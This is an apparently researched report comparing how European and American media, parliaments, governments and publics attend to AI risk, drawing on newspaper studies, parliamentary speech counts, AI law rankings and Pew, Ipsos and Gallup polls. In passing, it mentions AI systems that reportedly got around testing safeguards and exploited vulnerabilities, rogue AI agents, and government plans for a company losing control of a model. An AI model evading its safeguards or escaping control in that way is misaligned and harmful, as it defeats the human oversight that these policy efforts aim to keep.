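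### Newspapers in other European languages

Researchers have studied several other European countries, but their methods differ too much to rank the countries. Bruinsma and colleagues' study of Swedish opinion pieces is the most useful for existential risk, because the researchers read the texts themselves and put long-term risk in a separate category. They classified 11 of the 74 pieces as mainly about long-term risk, 31 as about short-term risk and 32 as not about risk. The pieces date from 2000 to October 2023, and the number on short-term risk rose most sharply after the release of ChatGPT.

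Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that long-term risk was not very present in the Swedish debate. It appeared in 11 of the 74 opinion pieces, or 15 per cent, which is higher than the 9.0 per cent for Europe in the 27-country study. The two figures are not comparable, because people often write opinion pieces to warn about something, and "long-term" also includes hypothetical risks short of extinction. The Swedish sample is also small, so one writer can change the share a lot. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 pieces, and without them the share would be 10 per cent.

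Nobody in the sample from a political party or campaign group wrote about long-term risk, and neither did any of the computer scientists. Most of the writers who did were academics in other fields, such as economics, philosophy and mathematics. So an EU country could have a debate about extinction in its newspapers while its politicians took almost no part.

In Spain, Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez (2026), in *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act*, examined how four large newspapers covered the Act between January 2020 and August 2024. They collected 306 items from *El País*, *El Mundo*, *El Español* and *elDiario.es*. With the help of software, they then attached labels to passages according to their subject. They used these subject labels 3,965 times:

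| Subject | Times used |
|---|---|
| Risks in general | 488 |
| Privacy and data | 277 |
| Benefits and opportunities | 247 |
| Bias | 199 |
| Disinformation | 159 |
| Effects on jobs | 135 |
| Democracy and elections | 93 |
| Existential and philosophical risks | 32 |

Risk was the most common subject, but existential and philosophical risks accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the labels. This figure should not be compared with the 9.0 per cent in the 27-country study, which is a share of articles rather than of labelled passages. The Spanish researchers also searched only for coverage of the AI Act, so their sample would exclude an interview about superintelligence that did not mention the law.

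The study covers the months when EU negotiators wrote the rules for models with systemic risk, while Spain held the Council's presidency. It found few passages about existential risk, which fits the view that references to loss of control entered the AI Act with little public debate, at least in Spain. Four newspapers in one country are too few to show that this was true across the EU.

The German study *Künstliche Intelligenz im medialen Diskurs* (Grittmann, Brink and Kann, 2025) examines AI coverage in terms of social justice, using 2,217 items from nine widely read print and online outlets in the year after ChatGPT's release. In a press release from the Otto Brenner Stiftung (2025), which published the study, Kann said that journalists sometimes presented AI development as inevitable and seldom questioned the commercial decisions behind it. Such coverage may be extensive and even critical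 without suggesting that politicians can do anything about AI.

Brink and Grittmann's *Diversität in der Berichterstattung über die sozialen Folgen Künstlicher Intelligenz* examined how about 600 items from the same period covered social inequality. The study can show how journalists treat present harms, but it was not designed to measure attention to extinction or loss of control. The title of an earlier German report, *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*, suggests that it found few futuristic scenarios. That report appeared in 2022 and so describes German news before ChatGPT.

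*Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) examines how discussion of risk changed in EU policy documents and media articles around the release of ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act. It found an emphasis on cybersecurity, the unequal distribution of computing power between regions, education about AI, and large-scale harms. Large-scale harm is the closest of these to catastrophic risk, but it also includes discrimination by a widely used hiring program. The study concerns discussion in the EU, so it does not show whether American media paid more or less attention to these subjects.

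### Share of coverage and volume of coverage

A region can publish more articles about a risk while devoting a smaller share of its coverage to it. If the regional percentages for existential risk applied to Britain and the United States, the 27-country sample would contain about 190 British articles on the subject and 535 American ones. This difference mostly reflects the size of the American media, since the sample has 69 American outlets and only 18 British ones.

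The volume of coverage shows how much material about a risk is in circulation. The share shows what journalists choose to emphasise when they write about a subject, but it depends on what researchers divide by. The 27-country data allow two calculations:

- As a share of AI articles, British and American coverage of harm was almost identical. Of the downloaded articles, 2,114 of 4,846 British ones (43.6 per cent) and 7,983 of 18,399 American ones (43.4 per cent) reported at least one harm.
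- Multiplying these rates by the regional figures of 9.0 and 6.7 per cent suggests that existential risk appeared in about 3.9 per cent of British AI articles and 2.9 per cent of American ones.

Neither calculation includes the number of articles about other subjects. Suppose that a British newspaper devoted 1 per cent of its articles to AI and an American one 3 per cent. Existential risk would then appear in about 0.04 per cent of all the British newspaper's articles and 0.09 per cent of the American one's. The American newspaper would therefore cover the subject about twice as often, despite its lower percentage in the study. The 1 and 3 per cent are invented, because none of these studies measured AI's share of all news.

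Other research also finds that just under half of AI articles mention some danger. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of articles with language about danger, such as warnings or descriptions of people at risk, rose from 37.7 per cent before ChatGPT's release to 44.8 per cent afterwards. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a mostly American sample from before ChatGPT in which 47 per cent of articles focused on AI explicitly addressed risks such as surveillance, cybercrime and biased data.

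After ChatGPT's release, journalists more often referred to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying which ones they meant, so the rise in coverage doesn't mean they were explaining the risks better. Such a phrase could refer to deepfakes, unemployment or extinction, and researchers can't tell from the phrase alone whether to count it as attention to catastrophic risk.

### What nobody has measured

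Nobody appears to have published a study that applies the same categories to newspapers in several EU languages and to American newspapers. There are no comparable figures on coverage of existential risk in the French, German, Italian and Dutch press, so the belief that continental European media neglect the subject is untested, though it may be correct. Researchers also say little about television and radio, which these samples include only through the broadcasters' websites.

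The 27-country study also doesn't measure prominence. It counts an article about extinction the same as one that mentions it once, whereas McCombs and Shaw separated lead stories from minor items when they studied Chapel Hill in 1968. American newspapers might publish fewer articles on the subject but put them on the front page, or publish more but place them less prominently.

The data are also old. The Swedish sample ends in October 2023, the German one in November 2023, the Spanish one in August 2024 and the 27-country one in October 2024. None includes reporting on the events of 2026, such as the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation, and nobody appears to have compared how much European and American media reported on those events.

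## Which parliaments and governments give AI most attention?

National parliaments still discuss AI fairly little, though they do so more each year. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) examined 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. AI or a related technology came up in 1.06 per cent of speeches in 2023 and 1.70 per cent in the first four months of 2026. The researchers mainly studied what politicians say about AI and work, so their findings are weaker evidence of how politicians discuss catastrophic risk.

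Well over half of the parliaments are European:

- 17 are in EU countries: Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden.
- Three are in other European countries: Britain, Norway and Switzerland.
- 13 are elsewhere: Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, India, Japan, Kenya, New Zealand, Singapore, South Africa, Taiwan and the United States.

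Chueri and Törnberg chose parliaments whose official records they could split into individual speeches, so their sample is not random. They covered only debates of the full lower house, or of the full chamber in single-chamber parliaments. That leaves out the European Parliament, whose members amended the AI Act, and the US Senate. It also leaves out committee hearings, where American politicians do much of their work on AI.

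### Finding the speeches about AI

The researchers first searched for terms for AI, automation and algorithms in each language. They kept the search broad to avoid missing relevant speeches, since they could discard irrelevant ones later. The search found 19,411 speeches. They then used Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick out those that connected the technology to work, for example to wages, skills or surveillance by employers, which left 5,317.

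To check the model, a researcher classified 538 speeches by hand. The model's classification of whether a speech was about work matched the researcher's in 97.8 per cent of cases. In a set of 190 speeches that included many difficult cases, the model's classifications matched a second researcher's 85.8 per cent of the time.

The share of AI speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent. Multiplying these figures by AI's share of all speeches gives the following:

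| Share of all speeches | 2023 | January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and related technology | 1.06% | 1.70% |
| AI and work | 0.19% | 0.57% |
| Everything else about AI | 0.87% | 1.13% |

Talk about work therefore accounts for about 60 per cent of the increase. Talk about all other AI subjects combined, from deepfakes to military drones, grew much more slowly.

Chueri and Törnberg did not count speeches about catastrophic risk. The share of such speeches can hardly have been above 1.70 per cent, since almost anyone who warns about losing control of AI will mention AI. It was probably far lower, because that figure also includes speeches about jobs, copyright, school software and factory robots. The data end before the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation, so they cannot show whether those events changed what members talked about.

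The study records whether speakers described AI as a threat or an opportunity, but only in relation to work. Lost jobs and income made up 53.1 per cent of what they said about threats. Another 14.8 per cent was about falling behind in the AI economy, which is usually a reason to adopt AI faster. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2 per cent were for investment and wider use of AI, and 21.8 per cent were for regulation or restriction. Even within regulation, the largest topic was protecting copyright and the creative industries.

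Parties discussed AI and work about equally often, but their views differed widely. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to work, while 80 to 86 per cent of those from liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity. Governing parties were also more optimistic than opposition parties, even after the researchers allowed for ideology and country. A parliament's tone may therefore depend partly on which parties are in power.

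### Which parliaments mention AI most?

Taiwan and Singapore had the highest shares of speeches about AI and work, followed by a mix of Asian and European countries. Chueri and Törnberg warn against relying heavily on such rankings, because parliaments have different rules and keep different kinds of records. Longer speeches, like longer newspaper articles, also have more room to mention AI.

Spain comes first by another measure, the number of legislative sessions that mention AI at least once. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, from Stanford University's AI institute HAI, counted these sessions in 73 countries, plus Hong Kong and Macao, by searching their proceedings for the term "artificial intelligence". The total rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. Spain accounted for 314 of the 2024 sessions, or one in six, followed by Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123. From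 2016 to 2024, Spain had 1,200, Britain 710 and Ireland 659.

This method favours parliaments that meet often and publish their full proceedings. Spain's figure of 314 days probably includes committee meetings, because few parliaments hold full debates that often. The method also counts a passing mention the same as a full day of debate, so a parliament that mentioned AI briefly on 50 days would score far higher than one that spent three whole days on its dangers. China's figure comes from a single document, the premier's yearly report, because its legislature does not publish full proceedings.

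The 28-parliament dataset by Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues cannot show which parliaments now give AI most attention, because most of its speeches date from 2015 to mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released.

Members of a parliament that discusses AI often may still say little about catastrophe. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, keeps an updated summary of what each parliament has done in *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025). Ireland's parliament created a joint committee on AI in May 2025. In its first report, that December, the committee asked for compulsory assessments of high-risk algorithms, more money for human rights bodies and better public education about AI. These proposals deal mostly with present harms.

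### Witnesses in Congress

The best American figures are for hearings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts the witnesses who testified at congressional hearings on AI:

| Year | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2022 | 18 |
| 2023 | 131 |
| 2025 | 102 |

The number of hearings rose sevenfold in the year after ChatGPT's release and was still high two years later. This is strong evidence that AI reached the agenda of Congress in 2023 and stayed there. The increase in attention was probably larger, because the count presumably leaves out Chuck Schumer's closed forums, which were not hearings.

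It is harder to tell how much of this attention went to catastrophic risk, because Stanford HAI sorts the witnesses into 12 subjects that don't include it. General AI governance had the most witnesses, with 113 between 2017 and 2025, and national security and defence had 74. Sam Altman's testimony about dangerous models presumably falls under governance, together with testimony about bias and privacy.

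The committees also changed whom they invited. Company representatives rose from 13 per cent of witnesses in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37 per cent in the one that began in 2025, while the academic share fell from 26 to 15 per cent. Companies know most about their own models but also have the most to lose from strict rules. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for the European Parliament, so these figures show how American attention grew but not whether it exceeds Europe's.

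### Why counts of national laws mislead

The United States also comes first in both of Stanford HAI's rankings of national AI laws, even though it has no general AI law. The table shows the totals for the main countries.

| Country | Laws, 2016–24 (2025 edition) | Laws, 2016–25 (2026 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| France | 9 | 10 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |
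| Italy | 10 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| Germany | 4 | 5 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |

Stanford HAI changed its method between the editions, and four of the totals fell even though the newer edition covers an extra year. Russia's dropped from 20 laws to five without any being repealed, so the rankings are too sensitive to the counting method to be much evidence of how seriously a country takes AI.

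A bigger problem for Europe is that neither ranking includes the AI Act, which governs the most capable models in 27 countries. Both rankings list countries, and the Act is an EU law. By contrast, a Belgian decree that set up an advisory committee on AI and a Latvian rule on AI in political advertising each count as one law. Stanford HAI says in its 2025 edition that it hopes to include rules by supranational legislatures in future.

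The AI Act also lowers the national totals indirectly because, as the Inter-Parliamentary Union notes, it reduces the need for EU countries to write their own AI laws. Germany's low total is therefore poor evidence that Germany neglects the subject. Some members have still passed national AI laws, starting with Italy in September 2025, but these mostly add to the Act or help to apply it.

There is no obviously right way to correct the count:

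- Counting the AI Act once gives the EU a single law.
- Counting it in every country where it applies adds 27.
- Adding up the older totals of the seven EU countries in Stanford HAI's top 15 gives 79 laws, nearly three times the American federal figure. But then the laws of American states should count as well, and by Stanford HAI's count they passed 150 in 2025 alone.

Either Europe or the United States can rank higher, depending on the measure. Counting bills would be no better, since members of Congress proposed 221 on AI in 2024 and passed four.

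### Britain after Bletchley

Governments' statements and the bodies they set up show more clearly what they think about catastrophic risk. Britain is the most striking case among Europe's large countries because it took up the subject early but did not pass a law on it.

In October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that people need not lose sleep over it and Britain would not rush to regulate. A week later he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration there warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintended. The declaration imposed no duties, but the EU used some of its language in recital 110 of the AI Act. The declaration's most lasting effect was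 probably to encourage governments to set up AI safety institutes, which study and test advanced models. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the summit. According to Stanford HAI, France, Germany, Italy, the EU and several others pledged institutes at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. That month the British institute also released Inspect, a free set of tools for testing models' knowledge, reasoning and ability to act on their own.

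The British institute depends on companies' cooperation to test their models, because no British law obliges them to allow it. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. It won the election that July but had not introduced such a bill by the end of 2025.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and other crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration, so many people took the announcement as a move towards Donald Trump's position.

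That reading is only partly right. The institute dropped its work on bias, a present harm, but kept studying catastrophic risks, including loss of control. That July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control. The experts drafting the EU's Code of Practice made much the same choice a month after the renaming.

Some British parliamentarians want the government to go further. ControlAI, a campaign group in London, has asked them to support a statement that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security and that Britain should bring in the binding rules it had promised. By December 2025, more than 100 from several parties had done so, including members of the House of Lords and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They are a small minority, since the House of Commons has 650 members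 and the Lords more than 800. Signing a statement is also much easier than voting for a law that a large industry opposes. But because their support is public, it is easier to count than support in most European parliaments.

Britain also spends more on AI than its neighbours, though this is weak evidence of concern about risk. Stanford HAI puts Britain's public AI contracts between 2013 and 2024 at $1.6 billion, compared with $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. The total for Europe was about $3.7 billion. The figures leave out most research grants and do not reflect policy reversals, such as when Labour cancelled £1.3 billion in August 2024 that the previous government had promised for computing projects.

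### France and Germany

France and Germany have mostly treated AI as a question of economic strength. In November 2023, only weeks after signing the Bletchley declaration, which warned of the dangers of AI, they and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in a non-paper. A government can believe that these dangers exist and still prefer voluntary codes, but France and Germany were resisting the strongest law anyone had proposed to deal with them.

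France hosted the Paris summit in February 2025, where President Emmanuel Macron announced 109 billion euros of AI investment, most of it private. After the Dublin summit in November 2026, Macron said there was no time to lose and asked Europe to invest more, decide faster and give its technology companies their first large contracts, according to Boursorama. France also set up INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security, in January 2025, though it mainly coordinates the work of existing bodies.

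Members of the French parliament have concentrated on the economy and culture. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, in March 2025 a National Assembly committee opened an inquiry into how AI affects business and competitiveness. In July a Senate committee adopted a report on AI and artistic creation. The report proposed ways to protect copyright and share revenue fairly.

Germany's parliament started early, setting up a commission to study AI in 2018 and publishing the results in 2020. Since then, members have asked the government about issues such as AI skills in schools and dependence on foreign technology. In October 2025 the Federal Council, which represents Germany's 16 states, asked for a single German system of supervision under the AI Act and, in the long term, for a joint European authority. A joint authority would transfer a lot of power to the EU, so at least some German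 politicians are open to European AI regulation.

The Inter-Parliamentary Union's summaries for Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland and Italy cover deepfakes, education, copyright, public services and the application of the AI Act, but none describes a debate about losing control of AI. The closest is a full debate in Finland's parliament in September 2024 on AI as a source of future success and of problems for society, in which speakers raised threats to security and democracy. The summaries are short and rely on what parliaments report, so debates about losing control of AI may have taken place without being included.

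### Finland, Estonia and other small states

Leaders of smaller countries made some of the clearest requests for safety measures in 2026. On 21 September, Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre issued an international appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They said that the rapid development of the most advanced models poses serious risks to safety and security if people do not manage it properly, and referred to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities.

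At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries supported the appeal. The countries included Finland, Norway, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and the Netherlands, according to the Finnish announcement, Tasavallan presidentti's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), which gives the aim as keeping the most advanced models under humanity's control. Leaders of more than 30 countries and representatives of the European Commission had since signed, according to UA.News' *Premier Estonii wzywa Europę do rozwijania własnych zdolności AI*. The appeal is not binding, but its main subject was loss of control.

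Finland and Estonia then asked for something more practical. Their letter before the Dublin summit proposed not only the common system for responding to incidents but also an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. Hungary had circulated a paper in October with two related ideas, which caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* describes, citing Politico:

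- a network of national contact points for cases in which a company loses control of its model
- a team of independent evaluators with security clearance, chosen in advance, who could help to prevent incidents.

These proposals fill a gap in the AI Act, which mostly sets out what companies must do. Finland, Estonia and Hungary were asking what governments would do in the first hours after a company lost control of a model. The Commission's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said on 9 October that Europe's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). She may be right about the duties of developers, but a rule that incidents must be reported does not by itself give anyone a plan for stopping them.

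Estonia's position changed within a few years. Kaja Kallas, prime minister until 2024, told other EU leaders that Europe should not concentrate only on the risks of AI. She wanted to give European companies an advantage rather than restrict them, and the one risk she singled out was to privacy (Postimees' *Kaja Kallas*).

Former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid disagreed with her even then, comparing digital risks to nuclear proliferation at a conference in Munich in February 2024. ERR News' *Kaljulaid in Munich* reports that she was most worried about small, irresponsible groups using small AI models, which are harder to detect. She saw no way to control them except by monitoring electricity use and tracking computer chips. She praised the AI Act as the most comprehensive law of its kind but wanted to remove its huge fines because she thought they would discourage companies from cooperating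 openly.

Kallas's successor, Kristen Michal, signed the September appeal but still wants Europe to build more AI. At the Tallinn Digital Summit he compared dependence on foreign AI to Europe's costly dependence on Russian energy. In their November letter, Finland and Estonia called for investment in European frontier models to help the economy and give Europe influence over how AI develops. They have a point, because a country with no expertise in advanced models will struggle to evaluate them. But if more companies built such models, there would be more places from which a model could escape, and European developers rushing to catch up might take less care.

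### Slow work at home

Several governments that asked for action on AI had not finished appointing a national authority to enforce the AI Act. The deadline for every member state was August 2025. More than a year later, 16 had not fully complied, according to the Armenian news site mitk.am (2026). Ten of these had made only a provisional choice, while Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not chosen an authority at all. Hungary was at the same time proposing a European network for loss of control. Sergey Lagodinsky, the German Green who wants an AI restraint treaty, asked the Commission to open legal proceedings against the late governments.

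The delay in naming authorities matters most for present harms, because the AI Office is responsible for the most capable models. Missed deadlines are still a useful test of how much attention governments give AI, because naming an authority takes far more of officials' time and money than signing an appeal.

Latvia also fits this pattern. It was represented in the September appeal, but its prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, was dismissive of AI when he arrived in Dublin two months later. A second article on mitk.am (2026) reports that technology experts, industry representatives and even some governments described paralysis, distraction and defeatism in Europe's capitals. The distraction is understandable given the war in Ukraine, but it means that a leader's signature is weak evidence that AI is on the national policy agenda.

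### Divisions within Europe and across the Atlantic

What politicians say about AI seems to vary about as much between European countries as between Europe and the United States. German, American and Canadian speeches about AI and work lean strongly towards opportunity, while speeches in Spain, Belgium and Italy are among the most likely to describe a threat. Stubb and Støre called for control of the most advanced models in the same autumn that Macron called for speed. In 2023, the British government was discussing loss of control while Estonia's prime minister was warning against too much attention to risk.

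Comparing governments by binding law gives a different result. The same duties for the most capable models apply in every EU country, whatever its leaders think of them, and neither Britain nor the US Congress has passed anything similar. By this measure Britain is closer to the US federal government than to France, despite hosting the AI summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and the United States differ more than any two EU countries do, although the difference is smaller when the frontier AI laws of California and other states are included.

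The conclusion about law is much firmer than the one about what politicians say. Chueri and Törnberg's comparison covers only the topic of work, and the evidence on catastrophic risk consists of statements by a few leaders, several of whom spoke just after an alarming incident. Nobody appears to have counted how often members of the Bundestag, the French National Assembly and the US Congress talk about losing control of AI. Chueri and Törnberg's method could be adapted to do this using the public official records.

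## Are Europeans less worried about AI than Americans?

Most Europeans are less worried than Americans, at least when pollsters ask about AI in everyday life. In 2025, half of Americans said that the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited. The median across the nine EU countries in the same survey was 35 per cent, though Italians were as concerned as Americans, and Greeks nearly so. Such concern is also a poor measure of how important people consider AI compared with other issues. When Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, hardly anyone mentions technology.

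### The 25-country survey

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports survey results from Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew asked 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans in June, how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel. The table shows the answers for the United States and the ten European countries, in per cent.

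| Country | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned | More concerned, under 35 | More concerned, 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 54 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 34 | 58 |
| Greece | 47 | 39 | 10 | 18 | 59 |
| Spain | 39 | 38 | 19 | 24 | 45 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 46 | 13 | 31 | 46 |
| Poland | 37 | 42 | 15 | 24 | 44 |
| France | 35 | 49 | 15 | 25 | 42 |
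| Netherlands | 34 | 48 | 16 | 26 | 41 |
| Hungary | 33 | 47 | 18 | 23 | 40 |
| Sweden | 31 | 45 | 22 | 24 | 36 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 20 | 35 |

With an average of about 1,200 respondents per country, chance could explain the three-point gap between Greece and the United States, but not the 21-point gap between Germany and the United States.

Europeans who are not mainly concerned about AI are seldom enthusiastic, and many say they are equally concerned and excited. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited is 15 points above the EU median. If people who are equally concerned and excited also count as worried, the American figure rises to 88 per cent and the EU median to 82, which reduces the gap to six points. Most people in both places feel some concern and some excitement.

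The survey method may also exaggerate the difference. Most Americans answered online, while Europeans spoke to an interviewer by telephone, and people often give more favourable answers to a live interviewer than online. Australians, who also answered mostly online, were nearly as concerned as Americans, at 49 per cent. But so were Canadians (45 per cent), Italians and Greeks, who all answered by telephone, so the method is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

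Europeans' lower concern does not come from knowing less about AI. In France, 52 per cent of people had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 51 per cent in Germany and 47 per cent in the United States. In many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be excited about it.

Age matters more. Among people under 35, Americans were much more concerned than their peers in any of the ten European countries. Among people aged 50 and over, Greeks and Italians were more concerned than Americans, and the gap between the United States and the EU median was 12 points, about half as large as among the young. National averages don't show that young Americans are nearly as concerned as older ones, while young Greeks are among the least concerned groups in the table.

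Pew did not ask about extinction or loss of control, so its figures cannot show whether Americans fear those more than Europeans do. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot but thinks AI might end humanity could reasonably answer "equally concerned and excited", and someone else might be mainly concerned about fake videos or losing a call-centre job.

### Nervousness and priorities

Another survey, the AI Monitor by the polling company Ipsos, covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. According to Stanford HAI, 52 per cent agreed that products and services using AI make them nervous. People in North American and European countries were generally more nervous and less excited than people in the rest of the world. Europeans and Americans were rather alike compared with people in Indonesia and China, where excitement was highest.

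Europeans have also become more favourable towards AI. Between 2022 and 2025, the share who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France and five in Britain.

In a 2026 survey by Ipsos and Google, people chose between two priorities: advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI, or using regulation to protect industries that AI may affect. Advancing these fields won by 65 to 35 per cent in France and 63 to 37 in Germany, but only by 53 to 44 in the United States. In Ireland, regulation won narrowly. The French and German results fit Pew's findings, which suggest that people in both countries are relatively relaxed about AI. But the question is a poor test of support for safety rules, because its regulation option was about protecting industries. Someone who wants dangerous models tested might choose either answer.

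### Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

In another Ipsos result, highlighted by Stanford HAI, only 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. This was the lowest figure in any country surveyed and far below the average of 54 per cent. That average overstates the gap between the United States and Europe because it includes Singapore (81 per cent) and Indonesia (76 per cent). The median across the ten EU countries surveyed was 49 per cent.

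Pew asked how much people trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. For this question it surveyed a separate group of 3,605 Americans in March 2025. The figures below are the percentages who had "a lot" or "some" trust. Ipsos did not survey Greece, and its British figure is for Great Britain.

| Country | Own country (Pew) | EU (Pew) | United States (Pew) | Own government (Ipsos) |
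|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44 | 43 | 44 | 31 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 49 |
| Netherlands | 68 | 68 | 35 | 48 |
| United Kingdom | 57 | 56 | 37 | 39 |
| Hungary | 56 | 56 | 56 | 33 |
| Spain | 55 | 61 | 34 | 55 |
| Sweden | 55 | 54 | 25 | 46 |
| Poland | 53 | 44 | 37 | 61 |
| France | 47 | 47 | 21 | 42 |
| Italy | 37 | 42 | 32 | 50 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 | 37 | – |

The two surveys rank countries so differently that neither ranking deserves much weight. Across the ten countries in both, the correlation between their measures of people's trust in their own government or country is about .16. Poland ranks first in one and seventh in the other. Wording may partly explain this, since Ipsos asked about the government, while Pew asked about the country and also let people say they were not sure.

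Both surveys do find that Americans trust their own authorities less than people in most of these European countries trust theirs. In Pew's data, only Italians and Greeks trusted theirs less. Americans trusted the EU about as much as their own country. Europeans outside Hungary had much less confidence in the United States. Across all 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China.

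This trust partly reflects people's opinion of whoever is in power. Among Americans, 54 per cent of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the US to regulate AI, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. The survey took place two months after Donald Trump returned to office, so the pattern might have been reversed under a Democratic president. In Germany, 43 per cent of people with a favourable view of the far-right AfD trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78 per cent of everyone else.

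Across the 11 countries in the table, those where more people are mainly concerned about AI tend to be those where fewer people trust their own country to regulate it (the correlation is about −.78). Poushter and colleagues found that, within 19 of the 25 countries, individuals who were excited about AI were also more likely to trust their country to regulate it. People may worry less because they think someone competent is in charge, or they may be pessimistic about both technology and government for other reasons, such as a weak economy. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

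Americans' distrust does not mean they want fewer rules. In a 2025 survey of all 50 states, which Stanford HAI also reports, 41 per cent expected federal regulation of AI not to go far enough, 27 per cent expected it to go too far, and about a third were unsure.

### Worry when asked, and worry unasked

American polls from the autumn of 2026 show widespread unease about AI. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Among U.S. workers, 27 per cent worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Gallup found that more people than in past years said AI does more harm than good, though more also considered themselves knowledgeable about it (*Americans Cool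 Toward AI*).

All these questions mention AI or technology. Gallup also asks an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents can name more than one problem, so the answers add up to more than 100 per cent. The closest category to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". The table shows the percentage of respondents who named it, beside the percentages for some larger categories, from Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

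| Problem named | March 2026 | July 2026 | August 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and poor leadership | 28 | 28 | 25 | 30 |
| High cost of living | 10 | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| Immigration | 14 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Environment and climate change | under 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advancement of computers/technology | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The July poll had 1,200 respondents (Gallup, 2026), so a share under 0.5 per cent means fewer than about six people. The rise to 1 per cent in August, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, is far too small to be evidence of a change. The September poll also cannot show much about the reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation, because interviewing began on 1 September and he resigned early that month.

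The category could miss some concern about AI. Someone who says that AI is taking people's jobs might be counted under unemployment, which 1 per cent named in September. But even if all those answers were about AI, the total would be about 2 per cent.

Other polls confirm that people put everyday costs first. In *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), Pew Research Center asked the same 5,062 Americans about AI and other economic worries. Half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, compared with 74 per cent for petrol and energy prices, 73 per cent for food and consumer goods and 66 per cent for housing. Concern about AI was about the same as concern about the shortage of jobs (48 per cent) and well above concern about the stock market. Later in October, YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) again put inflation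 first. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) found that the economy, health care and the Iran war were voters' top priorities.

These results seem to conflict with November's exit poll, in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The most likely reason is that the pollsters raised the subject. Politicians run a smaller risk when they ignore a worry that voters mention only when prompted than when they ignore one that voters raise themselves, such as the price of petrol.

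Europeans also seem to think first of problems other than AI, though the evidence is thinner. Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked roughly 1,000 people aged 15 or over in each of 107 countries to name the most important problem (Axios, *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's*, 2026). The most common answers were the economy, work, governance and safety (Gallup, *The World's Most Important Problem*, 2026). In Ireland, 57 per cent named the economy or the cost of living (AP, *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows*, 2026). About a third of Americans named politics and government, roughly the same share as in Spain and Slovenia.

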